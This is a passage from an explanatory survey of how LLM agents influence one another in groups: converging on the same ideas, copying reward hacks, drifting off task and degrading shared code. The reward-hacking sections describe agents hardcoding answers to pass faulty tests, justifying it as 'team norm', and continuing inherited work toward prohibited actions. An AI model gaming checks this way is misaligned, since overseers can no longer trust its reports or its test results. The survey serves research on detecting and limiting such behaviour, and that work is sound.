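Mythos 5 did well on both of Anthropic's tests, so a more capable model can improve on both at once. Doing so requires trust that depends on the source and the evidence. Anthropic compares this to courts, which discount the testimony of people with something to gain but protect a lone witness. Batra and colleagues found that agents do respond to information about a source: describing another agent as having a strong or a poor record on similar questions changed an agent's answer more than describing it as a professor or a member of the public. But a good record wouldn't single out the clinic's eighth agent, which is no more reliable in general than the other seven and just happened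 to open the right file.

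## Agents that grow alike and stop exploring

Agents that agree on a sensible idea can still leave other ideas unexplored. The clinic chain's manager asks the eight agents how to reduce missed appointments. Working alone, seven suggest text-message reminders and one suggests letting patients swap slots. They post their ideas on the board, and a day later all eight are polishing the wording of the reminders and none has looked into swaps.

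Most of the sameness in this example existed before the agents read anything. Seven identical ideas and one unrelated idea have a Vendi score of about 1.5 out of a possible 8. The agents' shared model and prompt account for the drop from 8 to 1.5, and reading the board accounts only for the drop from 1.5 to 1. Shutting down the board would bring back the idea about swaps, but the eight agents would still have only two distinct ideas.

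### Alike before any contact

Agents that run on the same model differ only in their context and in the software around them. Anthropic found that when those match too, agents often make the same choice from an enormous range of options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch the same name. In another, agents wrote short stories and criticised one another's work. The prompt gave no subject, yet several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Separate runs had no contact with each other, so the shared title must have a common cause.

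Using different models may help less than expected. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared agents' research ideas with human papers from the same research areas. The agents' ideas scored 0.554 on a measure of breadth, 7.5% below the papers' 0.599. Comparing only ideas from different models raised the score to 0.570, still below that of the human papers.

Giving agents different roles seems to help more. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents proposed changes to how a model is trained. A single agent produced the equivalent of 39.3 distinct clusters of ideas, ten agents with identical prompts produced 41.1, and a swarm with specialist roles produced 74.1. Agents can evidently use each other's work and still explore different ideas. In 76 of the 86 cases where a specialist's proposal built on a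 recent one, the two proposals came from different roles.

### What discussion adds

Chen and colleagues studied groups that do talk, using over 10,000 proposals on 20 topics in AI research. In a typical session, three DeepSeek-V3 agents discussed a topic for several rounds, and an editor turned the discussion into one proposal. For each way of organising a group, the team ran 50 separate sessions per topic and measured how much the proposals differed. In the table, effective diversity is calculated across all the topics together. The other columns are ratings out of ten that DeepSeek-V3 gave to 60 proposals of each kind.

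| Kind of group | Effective diversity | Quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctoral students, no leader | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| Senior leader with two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Mixed ranks | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| No distinct roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The experts' low score is surprising, since people usually bring in experts from several fields to get more variety. The experts' neuroscience proposals kept combining multi-scale models, synaptic plasticity and clinical use. The students' proposals covered memory replay, attention and alternatives to the standard way of training neural networks. Across all topics, the experts used 729 different words in 924 titles, while the students used 958 in 632 titles.

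In transcripts of the leader-led groups, the leader gave each collaborator a subject in the first round, and the collaborators kept to it. They began replies with phrases such as "Building on" or "Excellent point" in about 61% of sessions, while phrases of disagreement appeared in fewer than 1%. Collaborators' messages were also closer in meaning to the leader's opening (a similarity of 0.63) than students' messages were to the first student's (0.44).

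The experts' proposals received the highest ratings for quality and even for novelty, because a judge scoring one proposal at a time can't see that 50 others resemble it. Someone who needs a single proposal might reasonably choose the experts, but their narrowness is a fault for someone who plans to fund 20 different projects. The students would suit that person better, and their proposals were also rated easier to carry out.

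The gap in diversity is also smaller within individual topics. The scores of 8.08 and 4.65 come from pools of proposals on all 20 topics, so they include differences between topics such as robotics and causal reasoning. When Chen and colleagues scored each topic separately, the students averaged 2.75 and the experts 2.20, a gap of 25% instead of 74%.

It is less clear that seniority or leadership causes the narrowing. When all the agents talked as equals, groups of senior researchers were slightly more diverse than groups of junior ones (3.02 against 2.89 per topic). Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise narrows a group only in combination with hierarchy. This is harder to accept because their figures for groups without distinct roles, the natural baseline, conflict. One table gives these groups a score of 3.09 per topic, well above the 2.29 for leader-led groups, but the differences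 in another table imply a score of about 1.66, well below the leader-led groups.

Increasing group size from three agents to seven added little variety, but did not reduce it. Total diversity rose slightly, from 3.09 to 3.32, and it rose in 17 of the 20 topics. Diversity per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, mostly because the total was divided by more agents. Each session produced one proposal regardless of group size, and the researchers always compared 50 proposals per topic. Even if total diversity had stayed at 3.09, dividing it by seven would have given 0.44. The drop is therefore weak evidence that each new agent mostly repeats the others.

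The evidence on dense contact is also mixed. Groups whose members wrote their first ideas privately began with more variety than groups in ordinary discussion, and groups that split into small random subgroups regained variety partway through. Both results support the paper's conclusion that dense contact makes agents converge too early, but the results for the final proposals are evidence against it. With GPT-5.1, groups in which everyone saw the full history from the start scored 2.82 per topic, compared with 2.53 for groups with a private first round and 1.66 for groups in ordinary discussion. With DeepSeek-V3, groups of senior researchers also did better on every topic with full visibility than with a private first round, but the difference nearly disappeared for groups of junior researchers.

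The diversity score measures how similar the results were across the 50 sessions on a topic, which had no contact with one another. Within a session, the variety of ideas rose over the rounds, even as the discussion settled on a general direction, so these findings don't show a group losing variety as it works. A clinic chain that gave each branch a separate group of agents might therefore get much the same plan from all of them, even though every group discussed a variety of ideas.

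### Conversations that run for a thousand rounds

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) followed groups for much longer in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. Three copies of one model talked for 1,000 rounds with no task or topic. In the prompt, the team told them they existed in an infinite space without rules and could do anything they wanted. They had access to recent messages and a searchable memory of older ones, but no outside information. The team ran the experiment three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

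The conversations narrowed, though by how much depends on the measure. Each ten-round stretch contained the equivalent of 2.38 topics in the first 100 rounds and 1.65 in the last 100, according to a statistical model that identifies topics from word counts. The main topic's share grew from 71% to 84%. The Vendi score for samples of ten short passages fell only slightly, from 7.16 in the first third of a conversation to 6.96 in the last. Each passage was only 16 tokens long, and passages that short may differ even when the conversation is about one thing. The agents also kept using new words, so a vocabulary count would have shown variety increasing.

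Kong and colleagues had agents discuss six questions from Reddit for as long as people had. Twenty passages from the people's discussions contained the equivalent of about 11 distinct ones, and 20 from the agents' contained about 5. Many more people than agents took part, and adjusting for that cut the gap from 6.3 distinct passages to 4.5. The people also had different experiences and knowledge to draw on, while the agents were three copies of the same model.

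The agents' influence on one another may have had little to do with the narrowing, so the results don't establish that it was collective deterioration. Single agents that responded only to their own earlier output levelled off in much the same way over 200 rounds. Kong and colleagues conclude that the effect may not require interaction, and propose that it comes from how language models generate text. In a small Llama model, they found internal components that look up what followed a phrase earlier in the conversation and make the model more likely to write it again.

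They also tried thirteen remedies, including different prompts, mixed models, larger groups and random interruptions, but none reliably broadened the conversations. With only three runs for most conditions, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Chen and colleagues, however, found that mixing three models raised the diversity of expert groups by 34% on five topics. Their agents had a subject to discuss, and each model may have had different information about it.

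Earlier evidence of repetition is more dramatic but less relevant to current agents. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B take turns continuing a text. In 35 of 50 conversations, the two fell into a loop within 25 turns. One conversation began with a remark about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops and ended as a list of local businesses that the writer likes to visit. The models were old and had no training in following instructions or holding a conversation. Each received only the other's last output as a prompt, and each turn was at most 50 tokens. Maiti and colleagues tested the models only in pairs, so either might have looped just as often alone.

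Models trained for conversation can get stuck repeating pleasantries. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a debate about school uniforms in which Gemini Flash Lite began to flatter GPT-4o mini, which replied in kind. By the later turns, they had stopped arguing and were thanking each other for the conversation and praising each other's commitment in nearly identical words. Every message was fluent and courteous, so a quality check on individual messages would probably have passed them all.

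### Narrowing during real work

A task can push a group of agents in new directions, but the group may still settle on one approach. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tracked whether this happened in teams of five agents that looked for ways to protect a small model from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its safety training. Teams started with no human idea, one human idea shared by all five agents, or a different human idea for each agent, with seven runs of each kind.

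Claude Opus 4.8 sorted every method that the agents proposed into one of eight families. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the families over a moving window of eleven methods. Entropy in bits converts to an effective number of families by raising two to that power:

| Stage | Entropy | Effective number of families |
|---|---|---|
| Start, five different ideas | 1.9 bits | 3.7 |
| Start, one shared idea | 1.5 bits | 2.8 |
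| Second half of the run, all teams | about 0.4 bits | 1.3 |

The teams with five ideas lost their lead within about 20 methods, and neither kind of guidance improved the results. Variety clearly declined over time among agents doing useful work. But the teams differed only in their starting ideas, so we can't tell whether contact caused the decline. Five agents working separately might have settled on the same family. Settling can also be the right decision if the agents have tried the alternatives and found one that works best.

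In Anthropic's search for security flaws, agents shared a forum but kept finding new flaws. They built their own tools, and individual agents came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and a set of independent agents found 21, with only 12 in common. The totals aren't directly comparable, because the group used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere, whereas the independent agents had assigned directories. But the forum evidently didn't lead all the agents to search in the same place. One likely reason is that a separate agent accepted only new flaws, so agents gained nothing by repeating another agent's discovery. The agents also had real codebases to read, instead of only each other's messages.

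### Which tasks need variety

Variety matters most when a group needs only one of its attempts to succeed, or when it adds up what each agent finds. Examples include searching for security flaws, doing early research and looking for the cause of an unfamiliar bug. If each approach has a 20% chance of working, eight independent approaches give an 83% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.8⁸). If the eight agents try only two distinct approaches, the chance is 36%.

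Similarity between agents can also hurt their results on questions with a single right answer, if the agents have to search for the evidence. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) studied agents that researched the same question in parallel without contact. They tended to start with nearly identical search queries, so they found overlapping evidence and failed together. The solution was to generate a larger pool of first queries and give the agents the ones that differed most. With the same amount of computing, this improved results by five to seven points on questions that require several facts in sequence. A question counted as solved if any agent solved it, so a group would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

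Sameness is also dangerous when agents share a resource or a risk. In one of Anthropic's games, players could talk to each other and did well by cooperating. But they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which ruined their scores. Agents that chose to build similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

Other work suffers little or even benefits when agents are alike. The clinic agents should all store dates in the same format, and eight ways of naming files would only cause confusion. Chen and colleagues found less variety in proposals on physics and policy than in those on AI research, and argue that low variety is appropriate where facts or broad agreement limit the reasonable answers. Pushing agents to differ there may lead them to make things up. The needs of a single project can also change. On Monday,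 the clinic group needs many ideas for reducing missed appointments, but once the manager has chosen one, it needs all eight agents to build the same thing.

### Early signs

Average quality ratings don't reliably show when agents have stopped exploring, because the least varied proposals can be rated highest. Counts of new words are also unreliable. When Kong and colleagues raised the temperature to its highest setting, the vocabulary of one model's conversations grew 36-fold, but much of the new vocabulary was gibberish, and the conversations' movement away from their starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

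It is more useful to record the approach behind each proposal. The operator can sort proposals into a few broad families, as the jailbreak researchers did, and count how many families the last ten or so cover. Tracking has to begin on the first day, because the teams in that study lost the benefit of their different starting ideas within about 20 methods. In Kong and colleagues' conversations, a curve fitted to the first 50 rounds roughly predicted how far a conversation would be from its starting point after 950 rounds (the correlation between forecast and result was 0.69).

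Other clues in the wording of the logs are titles that reuse the same phrases, first steps that hardly differ, and replies that open with praise and then extend the previous post. To catch outright loops, Maiti and colleagues used a simple alarm that goes off when several consecutive outputs are almost identical in meaning, but by then the group has already stopped exploring.

When the number of families falls, the operator should check whether the agents tested the approaches they dropped. If the clinic group tried the slot swaps and patients ignored them, concentrating on reminders is progress. If nobody tried them, the operator can give the manager's original question to eight agents that have never seen the board. If several suggest swaps, or something else missing from the group's recent posts, the board is probably narrowing the search. If all eight suggest reminders, clearing the board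 won't help, and the group needs different instructions, different information or a person with another idea.

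## Cheating and other bad habits that agents copy

Agents that read each other's work copy methods as well as ideas, and some of those methods are cheats. Suppose one of the clinic's tests wrongly expects an appointment on the day the clocks change to appear at 9:00 instead of 10:00. An agent that keeps failing this test adds a line that returns 9:00 for that one date. The test passes, the change merges, and the board lists it as accepted. Another agent stuck on a bad test finds the line while looking for help.

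Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. Single agents do this too, but in a group, an accepted exploit gives later agents a method that works and a sign that the group allows it.

Agents often continue work toward a prohibited action that they would rarely have started themselves. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested agents in 20 scenarios where they could take a prohibited action. Depending on the model, agents took it in 0–5% of normal runs and in 40–95% of runs where they inherited work already heading toward that action. The researchers generated the inherited work with a modified Qwen model and inserted it into the runs, so the experiment does not show that agents pass such work on by themselves.

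### A test that honest code fails

The most detailed evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. About 80% ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to change or bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. The honest options were to submit correct code that failed the faulty test or to report the fault, so an agent that made the test pass had cheated.

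In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled an entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. This resembles a repository with automatic testing, except that honest work had almost no chance of being labelled "accepted".

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 4% of agents cheated when the record held only honest work, and 94% did when it held an accepted cheat. Live teammates wrote those records, and some problems probably tempt agents more than others, so the two sets of agents may have differed in more than what they read. Vaid removed that difficulty by planting the cheats, and the effect was still large:

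| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's cheating rate was 44% with no cheat in view, far above the 7% when it worked alone. The likely reason is a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents with an empty record or no record, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when they did not. A group can therefore start cheating without an example. In the live teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy.

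### Method and permission

Results from three of the experiments, put side by side, give a rough idea of how much each influence contributes:

| | No cheat to copy | A teammate's cheat in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about acceptance | 6% | 64% |
| Acceptance sentence, and label on any cheat | 44% | 96% |

The problems differed somewhat between experiments, so small differences in the results mean little. But agents clearly cheated more when they had a working method to copy, even when nothing suggested approval. The promise of acceptance also increased cheating when they had no method to copy.

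Agents often gave the earlier acceptance as their reason for cheating. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Written reasoning can leave out the real cause of a decision, so Vaid puts more weight on the experiments that changed the labels. A further test measured the internal pattern that appears in a small Llama model when it is told that cheating is allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), the pattern scored 0.49 when the model saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw an unlabelled one. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that the label had an effect.

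News about what happened to others can also change whether an agent follows a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) had twelve models choose suppliers under an environmental regulation that made the legal choice much more expensive. When enforcement was weak, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but this rose to 92% after it heard that another company had been fined. Hearing that someone had escaped an audit had a smaller effect, and the drop in compliance was statistically significant in only two of the twelve models. If agents in coding groups respond the same way, seeing a penalty might increase compliance more than seeing someone escape one reduces it.

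In one of Vaid's experiments, agents were more likely to copy cheats written by other agents (48 of 84) than cheats written by the experimenters (11 of 84). This may explain why the first experiment found a much weaker effect, with cheating rising only from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60 after they saw a working cheat. An operator who tests a group with a human-written cheat could easily overestimate how safe the group is.

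### Rejecting the cheat and warning the group

Agents can still see and copy a cheat after it is rejected. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Agents then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", and 59 of the 172 (34%) still cheated. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that a cheat had been accepted but that an audit had later reversed the decision and penalised the cheater. Vaid did not test whether deleting the code would reduce copying more.

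Adding a note saying that the test was wrong cut copying from 86% to 44% with GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% with GPT-5.6 Terra, but only from 95% to 81% with Luna. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that the record was only for information made little difference, with copying at 80% instead of 86%.

Warnings from honest agents prevented most cheating as long as nobody had accepted the cheat. When a team's record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning. That number fell to 12 after a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two such messages. The same warning was much less effective when the cheat was labelled as accepted, with 82% of agents copying it, compared with 20% for an unlabelled cheat.

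Vaid concludes that a warning needs to reach the team before the system accepts the cheat. This is sensible, although the experiment varied the label, not when the warning arrived. Where the message appears may also matter. When an honest agent's explanation for stopping work appeared in the record above its code, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without the explanation.

Agents that notice a cheat may also be unable to stop it. Vaid cites a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which research agents reported a cheat to the rest of their group but had no tools to keep it from spreading. The clinic agents would be in the same position if they could post on the board but not relabel a merged change.

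### Three rounds in a network of 256 agents

Most of these experiments measure the effect of one exposure. Vaid built networks of 256 agents to see how cheating spreads over time. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the other 191 could do either. Nothing in the record was labelled "accepted".

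When the honest agents stayed silent, 11% of the free agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. Three rounds later, 30% did, so the share grew by an average factor of about 1.4 a round. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12%. Without warnings, growth would have to slow down, because at the same rate the share would pass 100% in four more rounds. The experiment ended too early to show where it would settle.

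This fits the definition of collective deterioration well. Honest submissions fell from 89% to 70% over a few rounds. In a separate experiment, agents with an empty record almost never cheated (2 of 314), although that experiment measured them only once.

Copying explains the growth in cheating better than its starting level. About 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated at the start, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the first cheats had another cause. Seeing others fail may be one. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, even though nobody had shown them the shortcut. None of the agents with an empty record cheated.

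Overall, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and other agents cheated 2% of the time. The 2% probably includes the networks that worked on a different problem. Judging by the number of agents, there were four such networks. Each had a planted cheater, but all 3,055 free agents counted there followed the rule. The 1.4 therefore comes from four networks working on a single problem, so an operator can't use it to forecast how fast cheating would spread elsewhere.

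### Whether the habit lasts

Each agent in the networks worked on only one problem, so the honest result on the other problem doesn't show that a habit wears off. Vaid tested whether habits wear off separately, by giving agents a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated on the new problem if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record.

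When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each condition, the standard error of that difference is about five points, so the remaining effect could be chance. The habit seems to depend mainly on an agent's context, so restarting the agent should remove most of it, but a restart won't help much if the new agent then opens a record that still contains the cheat.

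In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the original cheater leaves but its code remains. They trained small open models until the models cheated on programming tests, then gave the models' passing solutions to ordinary agents as examples. The ordinary agents' passing solutions became examples for the next agent, and so on through six agents. The examples always came from other tasks, so an agent had to adapt the trick to its own task.

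Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally replaced the cheats. On hard tasks, which the model could solve at most half the time by itself, cheating continued in several chains after the original cheater had gone, and in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents it increased. Justifications in the code comments also became more common and more persuasive at each step. Qwen3-235B agents cheated 16% of the time when they saw ten solutions from the original cheater, and 87% of the time when they saw ten from the sixth Gemini agent in a chain.

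Hu and colleagues derive a condition for growth. Suppose each agent reads *k* passing solutions, and a small share *x* of these are cheats. The agent has a chance of about *kx* of seeing one cheat. Let θ be the chance that it then cheats successfully, and *u* the chance that it passes the tests when it has seen no cheats. The share of cheats among the next set of passing solutions is roughly *kxθ*/*u*, so each step multiplies the share by

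R = kθ / u

If agents read five solutions, copy a single cheat among them 5% of the time and otherwise pass half their tasks, R is 0.5 and the number of cheats halves at each step. If they pass only 10% of their tasks, R is 2.5 and the number of cheats grows. The agents are equally likely to copy a cheat they see in both cases, but harder tasks produce fewer honest successes, so cheats make up a larger share of the solutions that agents read.

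By this reasoning, Vaid's faulty tests are close to the worst case, because honest code could never pass them. If nearly all the clinic group's tests were right, the group would be much better protected, since most accepted changes would be honest. The remaining danger would be concentrated around a few faulty or very difficult tests, and an average over the whole repository could easily hide it.

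### Which models copy

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Every OpenAI model in the same tests was more likely to cheat after seeing a cheat. Hu and colleagues found nearly the reverse with slightly older models. The table shows seven of the 14 models they tested, each given ten examples from the same agent trained to cheat. The last column covers tasks on which the first attempt failed and the agent could try again after reading the test results.

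| Model | Cheated on first attempt | Cheated after test feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25% |

The two sets of tests have no models in common, which accounts for some of the disagreement. The instructions also differed. Vaid's agents were explicitly told not to cheat and were allowed to stop and report the fault, while the prompt in Hu and colleagues' experiments included neither instruction. A model that obeys clear rules may still copy its teammates' behavior when no rule covers that behavior. The columns also differ enough that testing only first attempts would have cleared GPT-5.5.

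A third study, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), suggests that peers have a more modest influence. It put 1,260 agents in 420 teams, again with faulty tests. A scripted teammate either said in the chat that it had cheated, said that it had left the test failing and reported it, or said nothing.

| Model | Silent teammate | Cheating teammate | Honest teammate |
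|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 98% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average barely moves because most models had little room to change. GPT-5.6 Sol agents never read the teammate's message, and 86% of them had written in the faulty test's answer before the teammate posted. Their cheating had a common cause and would have happened even if the agents had worked separately, so an operator who saw a whole team of them cheat might wrongly blame the shared chat.

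The high starting level of cheating may come from the instructions. Ozer and colleagues told every agent that its three earlier attempts had failed and that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. The second statement is much like the sentence that raised cheating in Vaid's experiments. The teammate's message was also weaker than a labelled entry in a record, since it described a cheat without showing the code. Ozer and colleagues found no clear spread of cheating between ordinary agents, but only 60 of the 1,260 agents posted anything, so the others had little to copy.

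Overall, the honest teammate had a larger effect than the cheating one, so good habits can spread too. But an honest teammate did not reduce cheating in the 60 teams that mixed models from different companies, where 65% of agents cheated with an honest teammate and 60% with a silent one.

Agents also copied the excuse for cheating. Among agents that cheated, 14% of those that heard the cheating teammate called it normal practice, compared with 3% of those that heard nothing. They tended to present it as a local custom, using phrases such as "the team norm" and "the team's established practice". These phrases are worth searching for in the logs, particularly when nobody has set such a norm.

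### When the group rewards the cheater

A cheating agent can affect a group even if no other agent copies it. Hu and colleagues had a coordinating agent assign each task to one of four coders, based on the coders' past solutions, test results and costs. Several coordinators chose the cheating coder more often than an honest version of the same model, because its record of passing tests looked better. In the clinic group, the agent with the fake 9:00 would get more work, and its code would make up more of the repository. The pass rate on the visible tests would keep rising, so the operator would need hidden tests to detect the problem.

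Cheating also spread through written plans. When the trained cheaters wrote plans for other agents to carry out, agents following the more influential of the two planners cheated on 2% to 41% of problems, depending on the model. With an honest planner, they cheated on at most 1%. The coder could revise its work and the planner could revise the plan, and neither had to see another agent's cheating code. Checking only code from other agents would miss cheating that spreads through plans.

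Review reduced the number of cheats that reached the final product. Asking coders to check whether their own work genuinely solved the problem lowered cheating in every model tested, although most models still cheated sometimes. In another test, separate agents that accepted or rejected each submission blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the original tests, so a reviewer should judge the code before it sees the test result. Review protects the product more than the group, because even though Vaid's reviewer caught nearly every cheat, a third of the agents that saw those cheats still cheated.

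### Ideas that take a team off its task

Agents can also pick up goals unrelated to their work. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested ideas they had designed to spread from agent to agent. In one run, a small team of agents assigned to write software took up whale conservation and began planning a project to translate whale calls. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and newer, more capable models tended to resist better, with exceptions.

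The ideas often lost their content as they spread. In chains of agents that met briefly and kept only their files between meetings, a message about the rights of AI systems turned into a general promise to take other minds seriously, and it kept spreading in that weaker form. The same kind of loss occurred in the telephone experiments, and here it helped the group.

Adding a short warning about such ideas to an agent's instructions protected it almost completely. The agents had this warning before they encountered the idea, whereas Vaid's least effective warnings were about a cheat that the system had already accepted. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the present risk real but limited, because the ideas take a fair amount of resources to make and often fail when the model or set-up changes.

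## Shared code and shared memory that get harder to build on

Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages, because each one starts from what earlier agents left behind. Suppose the operator switches off the clinic's message board. One agent needs a list of the chain's three branches and types it into the code for the calendar screen. Later agents do the same in the code for the reminders, the reports and the search page. When a fourth branch opens, the agent that adds it has to update every copy of the list. It misses the one in the reminders code, so patients at the new branch get no reminders.

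A shortcut like this saves time on one task and adds work to later ones. Most tests of coding agents can't detect the added work, because they start every task from code that people wrote. *SWE-CI* (2026) therefore defines maintainability as whether later changes to the code succeed, which can be tested only by making a series of changes.

### One agent that extends its own code

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave agents 36 programming problems that grow over a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files for text. Later stages add support for two more programming languages, then searches based on code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally support for another three languages. An agent that builds the first version around Python has a lot to rewrite at the second stage.

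Each stage starts a new session. The agent gets the new requirements and the files from the previous stage, but not the earlier conversation or the tests. The requirements describe only how the program should behave from the outside, so the agent chooses the internal design and has to build on it in later stages.

The benchmark has two measures of untidiness. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which goes up by one with each extra condition or loop. Each function has a mass:

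mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the fraction of a program's total function mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one large function (complexity 16, 100 lines) and ten small ones (complexity 4, 16 lines each). The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones have 16 each, so erosion is 160/320, or 0.5. An agent then adds a feature by putting more conditions into the large function, which grows to a complexity of 25 and 144 lines. Its mass becomes 300, and erosion rises to 300/460, or 0.65. Erosion would have fallen if the agent had written a few new small functions instead.

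Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of complicated functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding nearly identical branches to a program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages.

The benchmark dates from March 2026, and the table shows five of the 15 models in its updated results. The last row gives averages for 473 open-source Python projects.

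| Code written by | Stages that pass all tests so far | Stages that pass the new tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Open-source projects | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

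No model completed a whole problem without failing a test. GPT 5.5 did best, but in nearly half the stages where its new feature fully worked, its code failed a test from an earlier stage.

The agents also did worse as the problems went on, meeting the core requirements in 64.6% of first stages but 35.5% of last stages. The later requirements may be harder, though, and no agent in the benchmark received clean code at a late stage, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the code the agents had already written. The comparison with open-source projects is also rough, because many of those projects are mature, while the agents wrote small programs from scratch.

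Asking for tidier code had mixed results. With GPT 5.5, a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages that passed all tests fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases the code started out tidier, then got worse at about the same rate as it did without the prompt.

Only one agent works on each program, so SlopCodeBench can't show agents making one another worse, but it does show what happens to the code they would share. In each session, the agent has no record of earlier sessions except their files, so a different copy of the same model would be in much the same position. Starting each session fresh also rules out one cause of single-agent decline, a context that fills up over a long task.

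### Building on agents' code and on people's code

A better test is to give an agent the same task twice, once on human-written code and once on agent-written code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built a framework called CodeThread for this. They took 1,377 tasks from four existing benchmarks, deleted the contents of functions that each task depended on, and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the new version only if it passed every test the original passed and did not already solve the task. The agent then attempted the task on both versions.

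The experiment covered four models, each building on its own code. Agents did worse on the agent-written version than on the human-written one in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45.2% of tasks to 32.0%. GPT-5 dropped 12.5 points on one benchmark, but that comparison covers only 16 tasks, so the drop amounts to two tasks. In 454 cases, the agent succeeded on only one of the two versions, and 64% of those successes were on the human-written version. Each attempt ran only once, but chance alone would have given a nearly even split.

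*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used longer histories. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempted the second and third changes twice, starting once from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Five coding systems with two models produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

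Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code than on the developers' code. The gap was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. At the first change, where both attempts started from identical code, the scores differed by only 1.8 points in the opposite direction. When earlier tests also had to pass, agents succeeded 33.6% of the time on the developers' code and 19.6% on their own.

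Pan and colleagues then separated the pairs by whether the agent's starting code still passed the tests for the earlier changes. In the table, success means that the agent's code completes the new task and passes all the earlier tests.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Success on developers' code | Success on agent's code | Gap on the new task alone |
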